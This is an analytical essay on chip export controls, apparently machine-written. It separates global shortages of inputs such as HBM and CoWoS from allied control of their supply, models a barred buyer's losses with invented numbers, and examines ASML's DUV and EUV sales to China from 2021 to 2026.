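# Global shortage and allied control of supply as separate sources of export control leverage

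## What it means for a chip input to be short, and to be controlled

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission to send certain goods, software or know-how to certain foreign buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep China from buying the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the tools for making them. The Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023 with narrower controls on chipmaking machines. The policy depends on the fact that an AI chip needs several inputs that only a few firms can make, and most of those firms are in countries friendly to the United States. Writers on the subject call such inputs bottlenecks or chokepoints.

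Shortage and control are separate facts about a chip input, and CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) shows both. CoWoS is the method that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, uses to join processors and memory in a single package. It was short in late 2024 and early 2025, when four American chip designers were taking nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, according to estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. It was also under allied control, and remained so during 2025 as TSMC added capacity and the shortage eased. Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a single-author preprint, says TSMC did about 90 per cent of such packaging that year. A government that could forbid TSMC's sales during the shortage could still forbid them after it eased. By July 2026 TSMC's chief executive was calling capacity "extremely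 tight", according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026), but this did not change which governments could forbid those sales.

A global shortage exists when buyers worldwide want more of an input than all suppliers can deliver at the current price. Jurisdictional concentration exists when nearly all capacity for an input belongs to firms that one government, or several acting together, can forbid from selling it. A coalition consists of the governments that apply a control together and the firms they can bind. Outside supply is what a barred buyer can still get from its own producers or from sellers the coalition cannot bind. Leverage is the loss a government can impose by withholding an input.

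### How an AI accelerator comes together

Engineers at firms such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. The software lets them lay out billions of transistors and check the layout before manufacturing. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, lead the EDA market together with Siemens EDA, which has a German parent.

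A factory then prints the design onto silicon discs called wafers, using lithography machines that project patterns of ultraviolet light onto a light-sensitive coating. The older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Between exposures, other machines, mostly American, Japanese and Dutch, deposit material and etch it away. TSMC runs this process for the leading accelerators and cuts the finished wafers into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing.

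A logic die needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. SK Hynix and Samsung make HBM in South Korea, and Micron is the American supplier. In CoWoS packaging, TSMC places the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. An accelerator needs both its memory and its packaging to work, so the scarcest input limits the number of finished chips.

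### The signs of a shortage

HBM in the autumn of 2026 is as clear a case of shortage as the industry offers. SK Hynix has sold out of HBM and DRAM until 2029 and expects the shortage to last through 2030, according to CNA's *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit*. The Tribune's *SK hynix sells out AI memory chips through 2029* reports that, according to the company's head of HBM sales, customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply.

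Both signs can overstate a shortage. SK Hynix counted volumes still under negotiation as "sold out", and its signed long-term agreements covered a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. Unfilled orders can overstate demand because a buyer who expects rationing may place the same order with several sellers. SK Hynix said the volumes reflected customers' actual purchasing plans, but it was talking to investors who were nervous about a glut. In May, however, Epoch AI had already described all three HBM makers as effectively sold out, so the evidence does not come only from one company's earnings call.

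Long lead times and rising prices are also signs of a shortage. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that TSMC was considering raising the price of CoWoS by up to 20 per cent, and that delivery times for equipment had stretched to as long as eight months, from between three and six. The article relies on supply-chain sources, and TSMC has not confirmed their claims. TSMC had also reportedly stopped haggling over this year's tools and ordered them at existing prices, as a customer does when delivery matters more than price. A price that rises while customers wait for supply is better evidence of a shortage than a high price alone, since a sole supplier can charge a great deal for something it has in abundance.

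How severely a shortage affects AI chip designers also depends on who else is buying the input. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Makers of phones and PCs took much of the rest. The production lines were busy, but an AI chip designer could get more wafers by outbidding a phone maker. HBM and CoWoS go almost entirely into AI chips, so there were few buyers outside AI to outbid, and more supply had to wait for new capacity.

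### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all sellers:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is one seller's share in per cent. A single supplier gives 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms gives a figure near zero. American antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value.

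Akimitsu places the stages of the AI supply chain on this one scale. Several chip figures come from market trackers rather than audited counts, and the preprint marks them as such.

| Stage | Leading share | HHI | Where the leading suppliers are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software (EDA) | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | United States, Germany |
| HBM | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | South Korea, United States |
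| CoWoS packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | Taiwan |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | Netherlands |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | China |

The first four rows count firms and the last counts countries, a choice that matters a great deal for export controls. In HBM, three firms from two cooperating countries hold essentially the whole market. Counted separately, their shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent give an index of 4,174, the equivalent of 2.4 equal firms, and a buyer facing that many sellers might be able to play one off against another. Counting the two Korean firms as one raises the index to about 6,600. For a buyer that Seoul and Washington have jointly barred, the two countries act as one seller, and the index is 10,000. Design software looks less concentrated than HBM when firms are counted, with an index little above the antitrust threshold, but the same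 correction applies.

Measuring concentration by country instead of by firm is not enough to show whether an input is controlled. Akimitsu finds that the developers of frontier AI models have an HHI near 500 by firm and above 5,000 by country. The higher figure comes from the United States and China, which had 41 and 48 per cent of the frontier models released in 2025, but neither can cut the other off from these models because both make them. The HHI also does not identify who holds the market. CoWoS packaging and rare earth processing both score 8,100, because TSMC has 90 per cent of the first and China has 90 per cent of the second.

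A better measure for this purpose is the coalition's combined share, which is the share of output from all the firms that the cooperating governments can bind. The remainder is potential outside supply. For HBM, the combined share is close to 100 per cent on Akimitsu's figures. This measure is less tidy than the HHI because it depends on a political judgement about which governments will act together, but their cooperation determines whether a control works.

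Neither measure shows how much power a seller or government has. Akimitsu warns that a seller with a high market share may still be unable to raise its price if competitors can enter easily or the buyer is strong. The same holds for a government withholding an input. Controlling 95 per cent of the market gives it little leverage if the barred buyer can build its own plant in a year or do without the input.

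### How a government withholds an input

Governments usually control exports by requiring a licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, lists items that need a licence for particular destinations. It also requires licences for sales to customers named on its Entity List and for particular uses, such as making advanced chips in China. The seller works out whether a rule covers its product, buyer or purpose, then applies and waits for a decision. If officials review applications under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, and the requirement works as a ban. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey of the position in early 2025 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the United States generally treated controlled American chips bound for China this way. Japan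 reportedly declined to apply such a presumption to its own 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment, so its licence requirement may not work as a ban.

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to some goods that foreign firms make abroad. Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an AI processor for a Chinese customer. Under the November 2024 text of BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, American export regulations govern the sale if two conditions hold. First, the processor must be of a listed type and must either be the direct product of specified technology or software under US jurisdiction, or come from a plant in which any essential piece of equipment, including testing gear, is itself the product of specified American technology. Second, the seller must know that the processor is going to a listed country, or to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered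 in one. A sale that meets both conditions does not necessarily need a licence, and some sales qualify for exceptions.

Few advanced factories run without American tools, so the rule applies widely, and BIS has kept expanding it. In December 2024, BIS claimed authority over foreign-made chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin integrated circuit, and counted as American any circuit made with American machines. CSIS reads this as covering effectively every chip in the world. The same package restricted sales of HBM from South Korea. A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it requires a licence worldwide when a factory or packaging firm transfers certain advanced chips whose designer BIS has not recognised as approved or authorised.

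Even with a rule that broad, Washington needs allied agreement, partly for enforcement. The machines, engineers and customs records are in other countries, and CSIS counts allied governments' willingness to act among the conditions of an effective control. Allied law also has gaps that American law can only partly cover. CSIS found no ally with a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and none that had publicly put Chinese AI or chip firms under customer-specific controls. Unlike the American rules, the Dutch and Japanese measures did not stop their own citizens from helping advanced Chinese factories. The older multilateral route is slow because the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international body for controls on goods with both civil and military uses, adds items by consensus, and Russia is a member.

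Delay makes allied controls less effective. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their controls in March 2023, but Japan didn't begin enforcing its controls until July, and the Netherlands until September. According to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. After the first US controls, an American official had conceded that they "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

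Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would give allies with large chip industries, including the Netherlands and Japan, 150 days to align their controls on China with American ones. After that, the United States would use the foreign direct product rule to restrict their equipment makers itself, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The Dutch government prefers to decide licences case by case. Its trade minister told parliament in November that if the bill passes he will ask Washington not to enforce it, as Stan (2026) reports in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. A coalition's share of the market therefore depends on its members' continued agreement, and ASML's 100 per cent share of EUV counts as allied supply because the Dutch government has so far cooperated.

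### Denial and bargaining

Governments withhold inputs for two purposes, denial and bargaining. Denial means keeping a capability from the buyer for as long as possible. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, stated this aim in December 2023 when she said, "No way are we going to let them catch up." Bargaining means imposing or threatening a loss and offering to lift it in return for something.

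A 2021 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends using export controls both to deny China technology and to bargain with it. Under the brief's proposal, the United States and its allies would refuse China advanced chipmaking machines and materials under presumptive denial, so that China keeps importing its best chips, and would sell it those chips freely for peaceful commercial uses. The brief also suggests offering reduced export controls as a "bargaining chip" in talks over Chinese subsidies. These two aims are hard to combine. Denial fails once outside supply is good enough, however long that takes, and every licence granted as a concession weakens it. A bargaining control can succeed within weeks, long before the target could build a factory, but only if the target believes the government will lift it. CSET defines a chokepoint as an input that is necessary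 for advanced chips and available only from the United States and its allies, so an input can qualify without being scarce.

### Four combinations

Since an input can be short or plentiful, and concentrated or not, there are four possible cases.

| | Concentrated in one country or coalition | Spread across many suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Short | HBM | Electricity for data centres |
| Plentiful | Gallium | Ordinary quartz |

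Electricity is short in the sense that developers cannot get it when they want it. Akimitsu notes that a typical new American power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, up from under two years in 2008. But no supplier or foreign government controls the market, and the constraint comes from construction and permits. The shortages are also local, since nobody ships electricity around the world as they ship memory chips. Gallium is controlled but not short. It is a trace metal in common aluminium ore, but it is recovered almost entirely in China, which banned its export to the United States in 2024.

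The last cell, for inputs that are neither short nor controlled, is harder to fill than it used to be. Chips made on older production lines and ordinary packaging would once have been likely candidates, but AI demand has tightened supply of both and their suppliers are raising prices, according to Chen (2026) in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity*. Quartz, the raw material of silicon, still qualifies because there is enough in the ground for many decades. The silicon metal smelted from it does not, because China makes 87 per cent of it.

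## What a barred buyer loses, with and without a shortage

An export control costs a barred buyer the units it would have bought without the control and cannot replace. As a formula, with every quantity measured over the same period:

loss = Q − (O + S)

Q is the quantity the buyer would have obtained without the control. O is the outside supply it can still get, and S is the quantity it can replace with workable substitutes. If O and S together cover Q, the buyer loses nothing. A substitute is workable if it does the job at a cost the buyer or its government will pay, so an older machine that makes the same chip with more waste can count.

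A shortage in the world market changes only Q, provided the buyer's own factories are the only outside supply. In a shortage, buyers go without part of what they want even under free trade. A control therefore deprives a barred buyer of fewer units when an input is scarce, because the buyer would have gone without some of them anyway.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a coalition's firms can make 100 units of an input a year. The target, the country the coalition may bar, makes 5 units itself. No one else makes the input, and it has no substitute. The target wants 40 units and all other buyers together want 100. Demand is 140 units and world capacity is 105, so there is a shortage.

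If suppliers ration everyone equally, each buyer gets 105/140, or 75 per cent, of what it wants. Without an export control, the target gets 30 units, 5 from its own factories and 25 from the coalition. A control cuts off the coalition's 25 and leaves the target with its own 5. The coalition's sellers lose no sales, because the other buyers had received only 75 units and take the 25 that the target would have bought.

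Ending the shortage makes the control harm the target more and cost the coalition more. If the coalition expands its capacity to 160, world capacity rises to 165 and the shortage ends. The target would then get all 40 units it wants without a control but still only 5 with one, so its loss rises to 35. The sellers now lose 35 units of sales as well, because the other buyers already have the 100 they want.

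World capacity also reaches 165 if the coalition stays at 100 and outside supply grows from 5 to 65. The target then gets its 40 units with or without the control, so it loses nothing. Both expansions add 60 units and end the shortage, but the coalition can withhold the new units only if its own firms make them.

Sellers may ration unequally, serving their oldest or largest customers first and the target last. During the original shortage, the other buyers would then take all 100 of the coalition's units. The target would have only its own 5 with or without a control, so the control would deprive it of nothing. Once the coalition had expanded to 160, the same control would deprive the target of 35 units. A government that judged the control by its effect during the shortage would wrongly conclude that the input gave it no leverage.

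| Case | Coalition capacity | Outside supply | Target gets without control | Target gets with control | Target's loss | Sellers' lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage, equal rationing | 100 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Coalition expands | 160 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 35 | 35 |
| Outside supply expands | 100 | 65 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0, if the target already buys at home |
| Shortage, target served last | 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
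| Coalition expands, target served last | 160 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 35 | 35 |

A control can start reducing sellers' sales before a shortage ends, because sellers lose no sales only when the permitted buyers would take everything the sellers can make. If the coalition had expanded only to 120, world capacity would be 125 and buyers would still want 140. Under equal rationing the target would get almost 36 units without a control, so the control would reduce its supply by about 31. The sellers would lose 20 units of sales, because they could make 120 and the permitted buyers want only 100.

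### Paying more and going without

A control can harm a buyer by making an input dearer or by making it unobtainable. Akimitsu separates the two with a standard result from the theory of production. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input and x the amount of it in each unit. The input's share of the cost is then

θ = px / C

and the effect of its price on the cost of the product is

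∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

If an input's share of a product's cost is θ, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent. Suppose a hypothetical input makes up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a chip. If its price rises tenfold and the manufacturer keeps using the same amount, the chip costs 0.9 per cent more to make. If the input made up 30 per cent of the cost, the same rise would make the chip cost 3.7 times as much to make.

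As θ approaches zero, a higher price for the input stops mattering, but the manufacturer still cannot make the chip without it. Akimitsu considers gallium such an input because it makes up so little of a chip's value. Akimitsu also cites Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found in 2016 that natural disasters at suppliers imposed large losses on customers, mostly where the input was specific and hard to replace.

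An input's share of the buyer's costs affects how strict a control has to be. Barred buyers can often get some units through smugglers or intermediaries, at a higher price than permitted buyers pay. For an expensive input, that price gap is a real burden, so even a control that lets some units through does some harm. A buyer of a very cheap input can pay ten or twenty times the normal price and hardly notice, so the coalition has to keep out nearly every unit to hurt that buyer.

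### Coalition share and ease of substitution

Economists have studied this kind of leverage formally without assuming a shortage. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) defines a strategic input as one that is widely used, adds a lot of value for the target and has poor substitutes. Some inputs, such as oil and rare earths, have these properties for physical reasons, while others have them because economies of scale favour one large supplier.

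In these models, a government that controls an input can have complete power over an industry even when the input is plentiful. In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), a large country sells an input to a small one and has enough of it to keep all the small country's factories at full capacity. One industry in the small country cannot produce anything without the input. If its firms refuse the large country's demands, they lose the input and their profits fall to zero. The large country can therefore demand anything up to the industry's whole profit.

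The size of a coalition's share matters more as it nears 100 per cent. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, show that when a coalition withholds its goods, the effective price of the target's imports of that type rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here ω is the coalition's share of what the target spends on those imports, and σ, which is greater than 1, is the elasticity of substitution. A high σ means that buyers can easily switch between foreign suppliers. The authors use a σ of 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which are much harder to replace. Putting those values into the formula gives the following factors:

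| Coalition's share of imports | Easy to replace (σ = 6) | Hard to replace (σ = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 47 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 370 |

Going from 85 to 95 per cent raises the factor by a quarter when suppliers are easy to replace, and quadruples it when they are hard to replace. At 100 per cent the price is infinite, because the target has no other foreign supplier. The target's total loss also depends on how much it spends on the input and how well domestic versions can replace imports.

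In *On the Design of Effective Sanctions*, Hausmann, Schetter and Yildirim ranked about 5,000 product categories for bans on exports to Russia and similarly found that the cost to Russia rises ever more steeply with the market share of the countries imposing the ban. A government with a tenth of the market therefore adds more to that cost if it joins last than if it joins first. They also estimated that better coordination and choice of products could have raised the cost to Russia by about 80 per cent at little or no extra cost to the countries imposing the ban.

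The benefit of a small outside supply also depends on the size of the target. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) write in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that a medium-sized economy can resist much of the pressure if an alternative supplier has 10 per cent of the market. The target in the invented example wants 40 of the world's 140 units. If outside supply were 10 per cent of a world capacity of 165, the target would get 16.5 units and still lack 23.5. Those units could nevertheless prevent more than their share of the harm, because the target would put them to its most valuable uses first. The formula reflects this by valuing the first units most, but the example counts every unit equally.

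A shortage may still matter. Clayton and colleagues assume that the target is too small to affect world prices and can buy as much as it likes at the going price, so their formula excludes shortages. They also assume that the target has had time to rearrange its purchases, and they leave the time needed to build new factories to later work. Their estimates use 2019 trade data for broad sectors and don't measure any single chip input. They do show that a coalition can have leverage without a shortage, and that its share and the available substitutes determine how much.

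### What a shortage changes for the coalition

A shortage reduces how much the target would have bought without the export control. It also affects how easily the coalition can keep the control in place and how quickly the target can get around it.

| What happens in a shortage | Why it matters | Effect on the control |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition sellers forgo less revenue | They have less reason to lobby against the control | Strengthens it |
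| Home buyers gain supply | They get units the target would have bought, and have a reason to support the control | Strengthens it |
| Third countries have no slack | The target finds few spare units outside the coalition | Strengthens it |
| Outside producers earn more | They can pay for new factories | Weakens it, after a delay |
| Diversion pays better | Holders of rationed units can resell them to barred buyers at a profit | Weakens it |

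The two political benefits disappear as the shortage eases. In the invented example, the control gives other buyers 25 extra units during the shortage, and the sellers lose no sales. After the coalition expands to 160 units, the other buyers gain nothing from the control and the sellers lose 35 units of sales, even though the target's loss has grown from 25 to 35. A coalition may therefore abandon a control just when it harms the target most, because the firms that supported it no longer benefit. The end of a shortage can weaken a control in this way even if the coalition's share of supply stays the same.

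Spare supply in third countries complicates the loss formula, because a shortage can then reduce outside supply as well as Q. Suppose firms in a neutral country normally have 10 spare units. When the coalition bars the target, the target buys those units and its loss falls from 35 to 25. In a shortage, the neutral firms have already sold those units to other customers, and the target has to outbid those customers to get them. How much a shortage helps the coalition in this case depends on how much the target will pay.

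Higher earnings for outsiders have a longer-lasting effect. During a shortage, an outside producer can sell everything it makes at a high price, even if its product is second-rate, and invest the profits in capacity that outlasts the shortage. CXMT, a Chinese maker of ordinary memory chips, is in this position. The coalition's firms also earn more, but their investment doesn't replace what the target has lost unless the coalition lifts the control.

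A shortage's effect on diversion is less certain. Sellers who ration an input often keep its price below what some customers would pay, so a permitted buyer with an allocation can profit by reselling it. But other permitted buyers are also short and would pay well for the same units, and selling to them carries no legal risk. Diversion to the target becomes more attractive only if the gap between the target's offer and theirs widens. When supply is plentiful, an intermediary who buys at the normal price makes less profit on each unit but can get units more easily.

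### Controls that encourage outside supply

The main objection to the invented example is that it treats outside supply as fixed, when the control itself may increase it. A country that expects to lose access to an input has a reason to subsidise its own producers, and its firms have a reason to buy from them. If those producers succeed, the supply they add will make the control ineffective.

Clayton and colleagues include this response in a simplified model of financial services. A dominant country demands concessions from each target up to the point where the target would be just as well off refusing, so the dominant country takes all the gains from the target's use of the foreign service. A target can do better only by improving what it would have after a refusal, so it does best to subsidise the home version and shut out the foreign one completely. In the model, the dominant country can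 also keep more power by promising to demand less, since targets then have less reason to leave. The 2021 CSET brief's proposal to keep selling China finished chips rests on similar reasoning.

Full withdrawal is an extreme result from a model with many small, identical countries, but governments and firms have moved in that direction. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, it developed its domestic payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this partly explains why the financial sanctions imposed after 2022 had a muted effect. They also used language models to analyse earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by increasing research and development at home.

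SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, grew as American controls on it tightened, according to Dallas in *Rethinking Export Controls*. Between the third quarters of 2019 and 2022, its revenue rose from 5.8 billion to 13 billion yuan and its operating profit rose almost tenfold. Chinese customers such as Huawei, the telecoms company, could no longer use foreign factories and turned to SMIC, whose share of sales within China rose from around 40 per cent to more than 80. SMIC's spending on equipment and other capital goods rose from an average of 3.5 billion yuan a quarter before the controls to 10.7 billion, although its research spending fell. A control can thus give producers outside the controlling countries customers who cannot buy elsewhere, even when the world market is well supplied.

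The controls don't account for all of this growth. Dallas notes that SMIC also received state funds and government contracts, and a worldwide chip shortage in 2021 and 2022 allowed contract chipmakers in many countries to raise their prices. SMIC's record is consistent with the objection, but only capacity that China wouldn't have built without the controls counts against them, and the record can't show how much that is.

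The objection is also weaker the longer a factory takes to build. In the invented case where the coalition can make 160 units and the target 5, the control might lead the target to add 7 units of capacity a year. The target's annual losses would then be 35, 28, 21, 14 and 7 units, and then zero. The control would have failed by the sixth year, but by then the target would have gone without 105 units, which may be enough for a government that wants only a few years' lead or a quick concession.

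### Stockpiles and installed machines

Buyers can shorten that period by stocking up before a control begins. If the target in the example had 35 spare units, it would lose nothing in the first year and 70 units over the whole period. It could build that stock fairly easily in a plentiful market, but in the original shortage it was getting only 30 of the 40 units it wanted, so it would have had to use even fewer to save any. A long gap between a control's announcement and its enforcement also makes stockpiling easier, as China's purchases of Dutch and Japanese machines in the summer of 2023 suggest.

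According to Dallas, Huawei had been stockpiling chips since the United States imposed controls on ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company. Washington restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and extended the restrictions to foreign-made chips in 2020. Huawei then sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, partly to save its chip stocks for more important products. The stocks kept those products going, but the company's revenue still fell by 29 per cent in 2021.

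Machines outlast a stockpile of chips because production doesn't use them up. SMIC lost access to new high-end equipment and to the American engineers who repaired it, but it kept the machines it had already installed. With practice and a willingness to waste money, it used them to make more advanced chips than they could produce efficiently, including the processor in a Huawei phone released in 2023. A ban on machines stops a buyer from adding capacity and makes existing capacity harder to maintain, so its effect builds up over years, while a ban on chips begins to hurt when the buyer's stock runs out.

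### What the target needs the input for

Dallas also questions whether market share is a good guide to leverage. He argues that a chokepoint works only if it is part of a linear supply chain, in which each step depends on the one before, and only if the target needs the final product to achieve its aims. American firms had very large shares of the markets for both the design software Huawei used and several types of machine SMIC used. The controls caused an immediate crisis at Huawei, while SMIC's profits rose. The comparison covers only two companies, which differ in many ways, but it shows that a high share alone doesn't predict the result.

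Workable substitutes therefore include other ways of reaching the same end, as well as other sources of the same part. Huawei moved towards cloud computing, power systems and software for cars, which all rely more on software that it can write with fewer outside partners. It could recover as a business without replacing every phone chip it had lost. Likewise, the number of AI accelerators that a control keeps out of China may overstate the capability it denies, if a developer can train an equally useful model on a larger number of older chips. Doing so needs more money, electricity and perhaps time.

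## Lithography machines: permitted and barred sales to China, 2021–2026

The Dutch government has let ASML sell China many of its DUV machines but none of its EUV machines. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of a shortage from the effect of a ban, because ASML made both over the same years and Chinese chipmakers wanted both. In 2019 the Dutch government blocked the first sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer at the last minute, under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

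Chinese firms bought DUV machines instead. The best of these are immersion models, which print through a film of water between the lens and the wafer to make finer patterns. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a post based on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, reports that immersion machines can make chips from the 40-nanometre generation to the more advanced 7-nanometre generation. EUV machines make chips of the 5-nanometre generation and beyond. ASML has one competitor in immersion machines, Nikon of Japan, and none in EUV.

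### Chinese orders during the shortage

On an earnings call in October 2023, ASML (2023) said it had filled "significantly less than 50%" of its Chinese customers' demand over the previous two years. Peter Wennink, then chief executive, explained that worldwide demand for the machines had far exceeded supply. He also said most of these customers had largely paid in advance, so they had probably not ordered more than they needed in expectation of rationing.

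Chinese buyers may also have done worse than ASML's other customers. Wennink said ASML had "heavily under-shipped" them, and the company later said it had "underserved" China before 2022, as heise online's *Lithography systems* reports. ASML gave no comparable figure for its other customers. Its wording suggests that China's position resembled the invented example in which sellers serve the target last, and that a ban during the shortage would have deprived China of little.

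Demand outside China fell in 2023. Chipmakers supplying phones and PCs had too much stock, ran their factories below capacity and put off taking new machines. ASML filled Chinese orders instead, most of which dated from 2022 or earlier. China's share of ASML's system sales (machines, excluding servicing and upgrades) rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter to 24 per cent in the second and 46 per cent in the third, according to TrendForce.

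| Period | Demand outside China | China's share of system sales | EUV machines sold to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Above what ASML could make | about 15% | 0 |
| 2023 | Falling, with deliveries put off | 29% | 0 |
| 2024 | Cautious | 41% | 0 |
| 2025 | Strong for AI, weak for ordinary chips | 33% | 0 |
| July to September 2026 | Very strong | 23% | 0 |

The yearly shares come from Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* for 2022, Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026) for 2023, and Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* for 2024 and 2025. Caixin Global describes its 2023 figure as a share of total revenue, but it may be a share of system sales, because Caixin Global describes its 33 per cent for 2025 the same way and Zacks identifies that number as a share of system sales. Shares of total revenue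 are lower because total revenue includes servicing. China's was 36 per cent in 2024, according to Sterling's *ASML says in annual report export curb worries hit customer spending* (2025), and 29.1 per cent in 2025. China's share of system sales also varies widely between quarters, rising from 27 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 42 per cent in the third, according to The Edge Singapore.

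### What happened when the shortage ended

Chinese customers had wanted DUV machines in 2022 and had mostly paid for them, but other buyers were taking the output. Deliveries to China rose once those buyers stepped back, because nothing else held up most of the deliveries. A change in the law can't explain the rise, since ASML's Chinese sales were climbing while the rules became stricter. The Netherlands published its first controls on immersion machines in June 2023 and began enforcing them in September.

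The market for EUV machines weakened too. ASML took only €0.5 billion of EUV orders in the third quarter of 2023, and Wennink expected to deliver fewer of the machines the following year. The company sold 44 in 2024, nine fewer than in 2023, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Wennink attributed the dip to the industry's cycle and agreed with an analyst that ASML should build machines ahead of demand. ASML therefore had the capacity to make EUV machines for China. Chinese firms received none, but they could probably have bought some if there had been no ban.

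The EUV ban probably kept more machines out of China in 2023 and 2024 than in 2021 and 2022, when the shortage might have made a Chinese buyer wait years for an EUV machine even with a licence. In the slack market that followed, a licensed buyer could have had one much sooner. The number of machines the ban kept out is unknown because nobody can observe the orders Chinese firms would have placed without it.

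### Stockpiling and new factories

Chinese chipmakers also raised their orders ahead of the coming controls, according to Taipei Times (2023). Fortune's *Dutch semiconductor giant ASML blames transition year* (2024) described a rush to get advanced machines before the limits took full effect on 1 January 2024. The Dutch government had issued licences in September 2023 that let ASML keep shipping restricted models until then. Dylan cites reports that 21 DUV machines went to China in October 2023 and 16 in November.

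The rush explains at most part of the surge. ASML's lead times exceeded 12 months, so a machine ordered after the Dutch government announced its plans in March 2023 would not normally have arrived by September. Wennink also estimated that only 10 to 15 per cent of that year's shipments to China would have fallen under the restrictions due in January. After the deadline, sales to China were still €1.9 billion in the first quarter of 2024, down from €2.2 billion in the previous quarter, according to Fortune. China's share of ASML's sales was higher in 2024 than in 2023.

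Some of the orders from 2022 may have been precautionary, since the United States imposed its own controls on chipmaking tools that October. Parameter's *ASML stock surges on earnings beat while China concerns emerge* reports that Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, ruled out stockpiling in 2025 because the machines were in working factories. That is good evidence that the machines were not sitting in warehouses, but firms may still have built factories earlier than they otherwise would have, for fear of losing access. Even buyers who wanted machines urgently were limited by supply, because ASML had too few in 2022.

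ASML attributes the demand mainly to China's expansion in mature chips, the older types used in cars, power grids, telecoms equipment and factory machinery. Wennink said China was making more than half of the world's investment in renewable energy and wanted to make more of its own chips. Later sales fit this explanation. In July 2025 ASML expected China to provide about a quarter of that year's revenue. Its DUV sales there then beat expectations, while demand for mainstream chips elsewhere, ASML says in its 2025 annual report, stayed weak. A backlog from 2022 is unlikely to explain unexpected sales three years later.

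However, new factories can't explain the timing in 2023, because China's share of system sales rose almost sixfold in two quarters, far faster than anyone plans and builds a chip factory. Most likely, mature-chip expansion created most of the demand, fear of controls added to it and brought some of it forward, and weaker demand elsewhere let ASML deliver.

### DUV machines as a substitute for EUV

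The extra DUV machines made the EUV ban less effective. Chinese engineers can make advanced chips without EUV by exposing each wafer several times, and SMIC makes AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950 this way. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The figure probably covers only immersion models, since ASML sold 85 DUV machines of all kinds in one quarter of 2026.

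Industry insiders put the substitute's yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer, at about 40 per cent, against the usual 80. A factory must therefore process twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips, and each wafer spends longer in the machines. An analyst at Bernstein, a broker, told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers are "not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

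A control can therefore become less effective when a shortage of a different product ends. ASML's share of EUV supply stayed at 100 per cent and the ban held, but a permitted substitute became easier to buy. This raised S, the term in the loss formula for the quantity the buyer can replace with substitutes. If ASML's account of its customers is right, most of the new machines went to mature production, so the count of 340 overstates how much advanced capacity China gained.

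### How the Dutch rules tightened

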